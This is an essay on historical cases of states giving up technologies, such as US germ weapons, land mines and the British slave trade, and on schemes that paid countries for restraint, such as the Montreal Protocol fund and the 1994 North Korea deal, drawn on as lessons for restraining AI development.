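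A regulator would probably be blamed more for withdrawing a product than for refusing to approve the next version. Customers would know what they had lost in a withdrawal and whom to hold responsible, but people would not miss a version they had never used. When deciding whether to approve new versions, the regulator would therefore have the same reasons for caution as a review board. Lost learning should matter less for a product already in wide use, because its makers have had the chance to learn from their customers. AI Impacts is unsure how far limits on selling AI would slow dangerous development, since a company might make much of its progress without releasing anything.

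German nuclear power was already on sale when the government closed the plants, but no one lost electricity. Customers paid more for it, and Jarvis and colleagues found in the 2020 version of their paper that the closures raised most electricity producers' profits.

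## Biological weapons, land mines and the slave trade: whether value was lost before restraint came

Sometimes a technology loses most of its value before anyone restricts it. Canada, for example, stopped defending its asbestos exports only after its last mines had stopped production. A sceptic would say that states usually give up a technology only when it no longer benefits them, and that they sign treaties and make speeches against it afterwards.

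The thesis is hard to test because it invites circular reasoning. If we infer that a weapon had little use because an army gave it up, every case confirms the thesis. We need evidence of a technology's value that is independent of the decision to stop. Officials may have recorded what they thought it was worth beforehand, other states may have continued to benefit from it, or the state that stopped may have suffered visible losses. If the technology later becomes more valuable, we can also see whether the restraint survives.

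### What American officials thought of germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. A month earlier, National Security Council staff had written in a top-secret summary of the options that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The effects were hard to predict and could spread beyond the target. Retaliation would be slow, because it would take time to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, the weapons would probably be redundant, because both sides would be using nuclear weapons on the same cities.

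The staff still considered germs deadly, noting that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. The forgone benefit was close to zero because the United States had an even more destructive substitute, nuclear weapons, which the proposed ban left alone. The staff also described biological weapons as relatively inexpensive and within reach of virtually any industrial country. A cheap weapon is worth more to a country that can't afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States would have given up less under a worldwide ban than many other countries.

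The same summary covered chemical weapons and tear gas, and the policy that followed tracked the officials' view of each weapon's usefulness fairly closely.

| Weapon | Military use that officials saw in 1969 | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal biological agents | None clearly defined | Gave them up completely |
| Lethal chemical agents | Retaliation, forcing the enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing too | Promised not to use them first, but kept a stockpile |
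| Tear gas | Made it easier to kill the enemy in Vietnam with fewer American casualties | Kept using it |

Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), replaced the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" with two separate ones, the "Chemical Warfare Program" and the "Biological Research Program".

Political motives may have influenced the assessment. Documents collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programmes. The Vietnam War had made them unpopular. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had also given his former colleague Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Officials who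 want to drop a programme for political reasons have a motive to describe it as useless, and the council's staff listed "unacceptable" political consequences alongside the lack of military advantages.

Some soldiers saw more value in the weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the only body that might have wanted to keep an offensive capability. In 1964 the programme's retired head argued that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a conventional attack on Western Europe. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just as it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". That counts against any claim that the technology had failed. But a biological agent can work as designed and still be a poor weapon, and almost every agency that advised Nixon thought these were poor weapons. The 1969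 decision is good evidence for the sceptic, provided the thesis is about what officials believed.

### The Soviet Union keeps going

In 1972 more than 100 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession of the weapons but has no system of inspection. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued.

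The Soviet Union also had a vast nuclear arsenal but did not lose interest in biological weapons as the Americans did, which suggests that nuclear weapons alone did not make them redundant. Either Soviet planners saw uses that Washington had dismissed, or they believed the Americans were still secretly developing biological weapons. Wampler thinks suspicion of the Americans was probably one important motive. Senate hearings revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax. The hearings cannot have prompted the Soviet expansion, which was already under way, but they may have made it harder to stop.

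Washington's low opinion of the weapons also affected which treaty terms it would accept. The National Security Council staff had called the biological threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable", and had concluded that retaliating in kind would probably achieve no military objective. An undetected violation would therefore do limited damage to American security, so a treaty without inspectors was acceptable. A government that expected the banned weapon to decide wars would have needed a way to detect violations. The precedent is weaker for any technology that both sides think valuable, because the United States was willing to give up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

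### Land mines in 1997

Anti-personnel mines are cheap explosives that a person sets off by stepping on them or touching a wire. Military officers who defended them argued that minefields slow an attacker, push troops towards places where the defenders can fire on them, and guard ground without tying up soldiers. Critics replied that mines also restrict the movement of the army that lays them, and that a determined enemy gets through. A 1996 International Committee of the Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found that the mines had rarely affected the outcome. They went on killing civilians for decades after the wars ended.

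United Nations talks had produced only modest limits on land mines, because every participating country had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in 14 months to sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all.

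The United States, China and Russia never joined the mine ban treaty. The American government had asked for an exception for the Korean border, where it thought mines helped to deter an invasion, but other governments refused. A sceptic would expect roughly this pattern, in which the countries with the most use for mines stayed out and many of those that joined had little to lose. Canada, for example, destroyed 92,551 mines but had no hostile neighbour. When countries can choose whether to join, a long list of members is weak evidence that they gave up something valuable.

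The major holdouts nevertheless largely avoided using mines for years, according to Global Rift, which credits the treaty with making the weapon shameful. Their behaviour in those years also fits another explanation, that they fought few wars in which mines would have helped.

Finland is a harder case for the sceptic. It shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which would not join the ban. *A Small Sacrifice for Security* (Majamaa, 2017) describes an "overwhelming belief" in Finland that its defence depended on mines. Finland still joined in 2012, because its leaders thought the country's security also depended on a strong and cohesive international community. It then destroyed about a million mines.

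The sceptic can answer that a government should judge a weapon by its expected value in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mines would be worth 1,000 to Finland in a war with Russia, and that membership of the treaty is worth 5 a year in goodwill and influence. If the chance of war is one in a thousand each year, the mines are worth 1 a year, and Finland should join. If the chance rises to one in fifty, they are worth 20 a year, and it should leave. A government can therefore sincerely believe that a weapon is vital in war and still expect to lose little by giving it up when war is unlikely.

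### When the value came back

In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they would leave the Ottawa Convention. All five border Russia, and all cited the worsened security situation. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's, the last of the five, on 20 February, leaving the treaty with 162 members. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs attributes the decision to the country's defence needs after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and says Finland remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims.

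*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a November 2026 report by Anna Savolainen of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines the reversal. It lists political changes in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demographic and economic conditions, among the causes, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics drawn from the war in Ukraine. So Finnish planners changed their minds about how useful mines would be in a war, as well as how likely a war was.

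Finland now plans to buy a million mines, roughly as many as it once destroyed, for about €100 million, or €100 each. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that it is moving to restart production at home. According to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), the restocking will be finished by 2028, but Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, expects contracts by late 2027 and production only from 2028. At that price, reversing the ban seems cheap once a government has decided to do it. The delay is a more serious problem than the price for a country that fears an attack.

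The treaty's exit rules encouraged early departures. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the country is at war by then, when the war ends. Any government that might want mines in a war therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine, which joined long before the invasion, has declared the treaty "suspended" for as long as the fighting lasts. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension, Global Rift reports.

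Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll to new use, production and acquisition. The harm that the ban was supposed to prevent had persisted, and in Ukraine it had grown, but the five governments left the ban because their estimate of what they were giving up by forgoing mines had grown faster.

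Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, as have most other European members of NATO, so the withdrawals don't show that restraint always collapses when a banned weapon becomes valuable again. But they suggest that restraint is fragile among the countries for which the weapon regains the most value, and those are usually the countries whose membership mattered most.

### Britain gives up the slave trade

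British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries from continuing it.

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known sceptical explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the sugar islands of the British West Indies were already in decline and that industrial Britain no longer needed them, so abolishing the slave trade, and later slavery itself, served the interests of British capitalism. On his account, moral campaigners had been making their case for years and won once abolition suited Britain's economic interests.

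Seymour Drescher attacked the decline thesis in *Econocide* (1977), a title that compares abolition to economic suicide. Kaufmann and Pape draw on his figures and those of other historians in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. In the 1790s traders brought 771,000 slaves to the West Indies, the United States and Brazil, only slightly fewer than in the record decade before. Sugar production reached a new high of 310,000 tons in 1805. British colonies produced 55 percent of it, and their share was rising. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–1807, when Parliament was voting on abolition.

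High output does not prove high profit, and defenders of Williams point to a glut of sugar shortly before abolition that drove down prices and left many planters in trouble. A temporary glut would explain why planters were weak in 1807, but it does not show that the business was finished. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, and other countries' planters would not have kept buying them if slave labour had stopped being profitable. Kaufmann and Pape regard the decline thesis as discredited, and on the narrow question of whether the trade still made money in 1807, the evidence strongly favours Drescher.

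### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape put the total cost to Britain at 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

| Source of loss, 1808 to 1867 | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
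| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

These items add up to 1.95 percent. The published total matches the sum without exports to West Africa, which may overlap with supplies to slave traders. About 5,000 British people also died, most of them from disease while serving in West Africa or off its coast.

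The government's direct spending on patrols, diplomacy and compensation was a small part of this, at 0.14 percent a year. Nearly all the rest is business that Britain would have had if it had carried on, and estimating that means guessing at six decades of trade that never happened. Merchants and sailors who left the slave trade could also find other work, so the true loss may be smaller than the trade they gave up. The estimate includes the cost of both banning the trade and freeing the slaves in British colonies after 1833. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too high, because the real figure would still be close to the 0.23 percent of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

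Britons knew that opposing the slave trade cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, protecting sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year. Parliament then ended that protection, so there was a limit to what it would make consumers pay. But in 1850 it defeated a motion to withdraw the naval squadron from Africa.

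A sceptic could still argue that Britain, having banned its own trade, had a reason to stop its competitors from getting cheap labour. Kaufmann and Pape reply that by the late 1830s, when Britain pressed hardest, its sugar planters had no political influence and most other Britons would lose from more expensive sugar and coffee. They attribute the policy to Dissenters, Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as part of a national corruption that God would punish. The Dissenters were a small minority, but British politics was so evenly balanced that at several points a government needed their support. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a separate study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on ending the patrols, which found that support for the patrols was mainly explained by ideology.

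Denmark fits the sceptic's view better. In 1792 it became the first European country to decide to abolish the slave trade, with effect from 1803. The trade mattered little to its economy, its African forts were expensive, and its officials expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller countries to follow.

### Paying Portugal and Spain

Britain also paid other governments to restrict the trade. In 1815 it agreed to pay Portugal £300,000 for slave ships that the British navy had seized, and wrote off the rest of a £600,000 loan. In return, Portugal banned the trade north of the equator. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000 for an immediate ban north of the equator and a complete ban from 1820. Together, the two cash payments equaled roughly 0.2% of one year's British national income, a tiny fraction of what the whole campaign cost.

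The treaties did not stop the trade. Neither payment changed what planters in Cuba or Brazil would pay for a slave, and traders could switch flags when one became inconvenient. Britain then turned from payment to force. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850, the year Brazil enforced its ban. Cuba followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

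Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, also rejects the idea that the trade ended on its own, but gives a central role to treaties and the courts that enforced them. Kaufmann and Pape emphasise that Britain acted against the international law of its day, which protected merchant ships from searches in peacetime. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because treaties gave the navy a legal right to search ships and gave the courts a basis for condemning them, but achieved much less without patrols.

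### A ban that left the activity its value

In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They still wanted new weapons and needed to test them, so the treaty does not fit the thesis that value was lost before restraint came. But they did not sacrifice much either, because the treaty allowed underground explosions. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after signing as before. Testing underground was harder and ruled out the very largest explosions, but it gave designers most of the information they wanted and released far less fallout.

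France and China had less experience of nuclear testing and refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground tests. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. As with the CFC ban, the countries best placed to use the substitute, in this case underground testing, found it easiest to accept the restriction.

### Whether hindsight makes restraint look cheap

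The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases of technologies that states delayed or abandoned. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argues that people underestimate how often this happens, because they remember the dangerous weapons that states built but mostly forget those that were only planned. When people do notice an unbuilt technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, remained a plan.

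Many of the cases on the list have an explanation other than restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further before refuelling. Some governments that abandoned nuclear weapons, such as South Korea's, could rely on American protection instead. Maas accepts that in some cases officials thought a technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and attributes only "a few" cases to genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

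Neither a technology's later obscurity nor its inventor's enthusiasm proves how valuable it was. Records from before the decision to restrict it are better evidence. For biological weapons, these records support doubts about their value, because American officials wrote down their low opinion of the weapons while the programme was still running. Planters, merchants and foreign competitors, by contrast, all behaved as if the slave trade was profitable, and abolitionists voted to end it anyway.

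The thesis is therefore false as a universal rule, since Britain gave up a profitable slave trade and Germany later closed nuclear plants that were still saving it money. It is much better as a description of what usually happens. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear example of a state sacrificing so much for an international moral cause. The thesis also needs two amendments. A state can lose little by giving up a technology that is as powerful as ever if it has something else that does the job, as nuclear weapons did in 1969 and underground tests did in 1963. A technology's value can also be low only temporarily, as the return of land mines shows.

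Most of these factors make restraint harder for AI, and Maas describes related conditions that helped in the past. Abandoned projects often needed many years of work before they produced anything useful or sellable, and the eventual reward was uncertain. AI companies sell each new version, which was less true when Maas was writing in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. Often a single institution also controlled the whole project and could cancel it. In the early 1990s, the Pentagon's research agency ended its ten-year programme to build "machines that think" by moving the money elsewhere. No agency could do that to frontier AI today, because several companies in more than one country pay for it. Maas also thinks that public aversion to AI is absent or weaker, and that AI lacks many of the features that have helped states agree to ban weapons. Maas still considers restraint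 worth preparing for as a backup in case nobody can make advanced AI safe.

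## How countries have been paid to give up a technology or resource

When a country would lose more than it gains from a restriction, other countries can offer to make up the difference. Britain's payments to Portugal and Spain did not stop the slave trade. Governments have since tried other ways of compensating countries, with very different results.

| Arrangement | Given up | Offered in return | Proof | Result |
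|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, from 1991 | CFCs and related chemicals | Grants for the extra cost of switching | Independent checks before each instalment | Nearly all targets met |
| Fur seal treaty, 1911 | Hunting seals at sea | A share of the skins taken on land | Patrols and officially marked skins | Herd recovered; treaty lasted 30 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons | Help with civilian nuclear technology | International inspections | Nearly universal membership, lasting complaints about the help |
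| North Korean reactor deal, 1994 | Making plutonium | Two power reactors and fuel oil | Inspectors at the frozen sites | Collapsed in 2002 |
| Yasuní offer, 2007 | Oil under a national park | Half its expected value | Refundable certificates | Raised under 1 percent; drilling went ahead |

### Paying factories to change chemicals

China and India expected to use many more CFCs as their people bought refrigerators, and both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until richer countries promised money. The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund in 1990. The Fund gives its budget for 1991 to 1993 as $160 million, while the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) gives $240 million. The difference matches the $80 million that donors had offered to add if China and India joined, which both soon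 did.

The treaty's finance rules, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, require the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of complying. These are the costs that the restriction adds to what a business would have spent anyway. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents, retraining, the early closure of plants and higher running costs. Assessors take savings into account, and the Fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

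Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year, and the new refrigerant and parts add $3 to the cost of each. The grant might be calculated as follows, using invented figures and a one-year transition period.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $800,000 |
| Patents and licences | $100,000 |
| Retraining | $50,000 |
| Dearer refrigerant and parts, one year | $300,000 |
| Savings on maintenance, one year | −$100,000 |
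| Grant | $1,150,000 |

If a foreign company owned a fifth of the factory, the grant would fall by a fifth to $920,000, because foreign-owned shares do not qualify. After the first year, the owner or the customers would bear the remaining $200,000 a year, or $2 a refrigerator. The Fund would pay nothing for profits the owner had hoped to make by expanding production with CFCs. It also refused to pay for converting CFC equipment installed after July 1995, so nobody could build a factory in order to be paid to convert it.

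Costs have to be "agreed", so neither side can set the price alone. Each grant needs approval from an Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones. If the parties to the treaty have to vote on funding, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total grants at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. That is about $130 million a year since 1991. When the total was $3.6 billion, *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023) calculated that the projects had avoided greenhouse gases at a cost of seven cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. This probably understates the cost, since some factories would have switched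 without a grant once CFCs became scarce, but the true figure could be many times higher and still be very low.

### Whether the countries complied

Most developing countries have kept to the treaty's timetable. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of 19 governments that finance international organisations, found that the Fund had met or was on track to meet the vast majority of its targets. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that developing countries are ahead of schedule in giving up HCFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all countries have met their first targets for HFCs and that developing countries' use began to fall in 2023.

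It is hard to tell how much of this the money achieved, because countries that took the grants also had other reasons to comply. CFCs became harder to buy as the large producers closed their plants, and members can cut off trade with a country that breaks the rules. They first did so in November 2025, when they suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

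The Fund pays for national plans in instalments, each of which requires independent verification. MOPAN counts this among the Fund's main strengths, but the checks missed a large violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although governments had reported that production was over. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Dreyfus and colleagues report that the Executive Committee responded by cutting $252.7 million from funding it had already agreed, and that emissions soon fell. The Chinese government also closed illegal factories, so the lost money may not have been the main reason. The Fund could impose the penalty only because it had not yet paid out everything it had promised.

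### The 2026 budget

In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is carried over. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported, so the budget covers 41 to 57 percent of it. Donors are contributing less new money than in any of the eleven earlier rounds the panel lists, the smallest of which raised $400 million.

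Governments disagree about whether this is a shortfall. At talks in July, the United States and Australia said the previous round had far exceeded what developing countries needed. The panel had calculated cuts from each country's official baseline, but donors wanted it to use actual consumption, which is often lower. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted a budget that matched the panel's estimate. The Environmental Investigation Agency regards unspent money as a missed opportunity to cut emissions further.

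Recent spending gives the donors' position some support. The Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025) records $138 million in approved grants that year, or about $415 million over three years at that rate. But the next three years will be more demanding, because developing countries have to give up nearly all remaining HCFCs by 2030 while making or preparing their first cuts in HFCs. The budget looks large enough to continue at the present pace but too small for everything the panel had in mind.

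### A share of the seal skins

The fur seal treaty of 1911 compensated countries without anyone having to calculate their losses. North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands and spend the rest of the year at sea. On the Pribilof Islands, off Alaska, American hunters mostly killed young males, which the herd could spare because one male mates with many females. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted in open water, where they could not tell males from females. Many of the seals they shot sank before the crews could collect them, and the pups of dead mothers starved on shore. The Pribilof herd fell from around two million in the late 1860s to a few hundred thousand at most by 1911.

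The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian sealing ships in the Bering Sea, but an international tribunal ruled in 1893 that the country had no right to protect the seals beyond its own waters. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress to consider whether it would be better to exterminate the herd humanely than to keep protecting it for the benefit of hunters at sea.

Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea, except for indigenous people using traditional methods. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands, and Japan another 15 percent. In a year when the Americans took 20,000 skins, Canada and Japan would receive 3,000 each, and the United States would keep 14,000. Japan gave each of the other three 10 percent of the skins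 from its own small herd. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, and promised each $10,000 for any year in which it banned killing seals on its islands to let the herd recover.

Hunting on land was a substitute for hunting at sea, and a better way to get the same skins. The countries that had to stop hunting at sea did not own the islands, so the shares gave them a stake in the hunting on land. Their income would grow with the herd, which gave them a reason to obey the ban. Cheating was fairly easy to spot because patrols could search ships and the four countries refused to import skins without official marks. Britain's membership helped because London was the main market for sealskin.

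The herd had grown to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan left the treaty in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating fish its fleets wanted. The four countries made a new treaty in 1957 that again gave Canada and Japan 15 percent each.

### Civilian reactors for countries without bombs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without them. Article IV was part of what those members got in return. It affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with special consideration for developing countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The treaty also promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which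 some engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours, but members gained nothing from this because nobody found a use that justified the radioactive fallout.

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no sum, supplier or deadline, and many developing countries complain that they have received too little. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment even to members of the treaty. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had built nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. The exception gave India access to civilian nuclear trade, which was supposed to be a reward for countries that joined and renounced the bomb.

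The exporters' caution is understandable, because civilian help trains engineers and can supply equipment that a weapons programme also needs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, after promising to use both for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. But Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions. Both findings can be true if civilian help makes a country more able to build a bomb, while its willingness to do so depends on other things.

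Suppliers can reduce the danger of sharing a technology by choosing which parts to provide. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent fuel, the two steps that can produce material for a bomb. It bought four reactors from South Korea and imports the fuel. Suppliers would have a similar choice if they offered countries access to advanced AI in return for accepting limits on it.

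### The 1994 deal with North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union was offering it power reactors, which the Soviets never built. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, then bargained with the United States for 16 months.

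Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea froze a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. In return, it was to receive two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making bomb material, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was finished. The three frozen reactors would have produced about 255 megawatts of electricity, and the new ones were to produce about 2,000, nearly eight times as much. The United States and its allies were therefore paying North Korea to give up the option of building bombs, as well as replacing its lost power.

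Inspectors stayed at the frozen sites and confirmed that they were idle. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier plutonium until the key parts of the new reactors were ready for delivery, which left the hardest check until late in the deal. The benefits were also slow to arrive. Congress disliked the deal and was slow to fund the oil, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

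Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in January 2003, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006. By then, South Korea, Japan and the other backers had spent about $1.5 billion on reactors they never finished.

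The deal still kept North Korea from making new plutonium at the frozen sites for eight years. The two larger reactors, which could have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, deteriorated so badly that North Korea never completed them. But the country had kept its working reactor and its expertise, and could resume production within months of the oil deliveries stopping.

### Ecuador offers to leave its oil in the ground

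In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil, roughly a fifth of the country's reserves, under Yasuní National Park. The park is an exceptionally diverse part of the Amazon rainforest and home to indigenous groups that avoid contact with outsiders. In return, Correa wanted other countries to pay $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador then expected to earn from the oil.

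The United Nations opened a trust fund for the money in 2010. Contributors would receive certificates that Ecuador promised to redeem, without interest, if it extracted the oil. This offered some protection, though a government that drilled because it needed money might also have been unable to repay them. The state oil company meanwhile kept preparing to drill in case the offer failed.

By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target. Pledges totaled $116 million, including money for related projects. Correa cancelled the offer, saying that the world had failed Ecuador, and production began in 2016.

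The 2008 financial crisis had made donors less generous, but some also objected to the idea itself. Although Germany's parliament had supported the plan, its development minister refused in 2010 to pay into the fund. He did not want to reward a country for not doing something, and he worried that other oil producers would ask for the same. Another concern was that for each barrel Ecuador left in the ground, other countries would probably pump part of a barrel more. That would reduce the climate benefit, but the forest would still be protected.

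In a referendum in August 2023, 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the field, which by then supplied more than a tenth of the country's oil. The government estimated the loss at $1.2 billion a year, and nobody was offering to cover any of it. In Orellana, the province where the field lies, most people voted to continue drilling. The government has been slow to give up the revenue. It shut the first well a year after the vote and said that closing the rest would take until 2029.

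### Setting the price

The Multilateral Fund can check most of what it pays for because equipment and retraining are invoiced. The price Ecuador asked depended on a forecast of oil prices over decades. The oil was originally valued at about $7 billion, but by 2013 Correa was valuing it at $18 billion. If donors had paid the full $3.6 billion, they would have covered half of the first figure but only a fifth of the second, and a later president would have been under heavy pressure to drill. The seal treaty avoided this problem by fixing the payments as percentages, so they rose when sealskin became more valuable.

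Paying for a change according to its value to the world can cost far more than covering the expense of making it. Factories that produce HCFC-22, a refrigerant, also create HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they can burn cheaply. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits for burning it, and at times the credits brought in more than the refrigerant did. Investigators found signs that some factories were making extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. The Multilateral Fund now pays for the equipment and running costs, which gives factories much less reason to produce extra gas.

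### Threats and unreliable donors

Paying for restraint rewards countries that seem ready to do harm. North Korea was promised reactors after threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ecuador in effect warned that it would drill unless others paid, though it owned the oil and had broken no promise. China and India also held out for money, but the ozone treaty would have imposed costs on them to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. Donors often can't tell whether a country is bluffing. For example, a country whose oil is too expensive to extract can still ask to be paid for leaving it in the ground.

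Rules can make threats less profitable. The Multilateral Fund gave no grants for CFC factories built after a cut-off date, and because it pays only for extra costs, countries have little to gain from bluffing. No such rule was available for North Korea. Other countries would pay it to give up its plutonium only because the plutonium was dangerous, so the more dangerous it looked, the more they would pay.

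Donors also have reasons to hold back. Each benefits if a restriction holds, whoever pays for it, so each would prefer that the others pay. Yasuní relied on voluntary gifts and raised almost nothing. Rich countries' contributions to the Multilateral Fund follow the United Nations scale, which bases each country's share on its ability to pay, but they still have to agree on the total every three years. In the North Korean case, an American president made a promise that depended on funding from a Congress that opposed it.

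### Paying for a switch and paying to go without

A late or missing payment does less damage if the recipient has already switched to a working substitute. A factory that has installed new equipment and trained its staff has little reason to go back to CFCs, especially when nobody sells them. By contrast, North Korea could restart its reactor, and Ecuador's oil stayed in the ground, where any future government could extract it.

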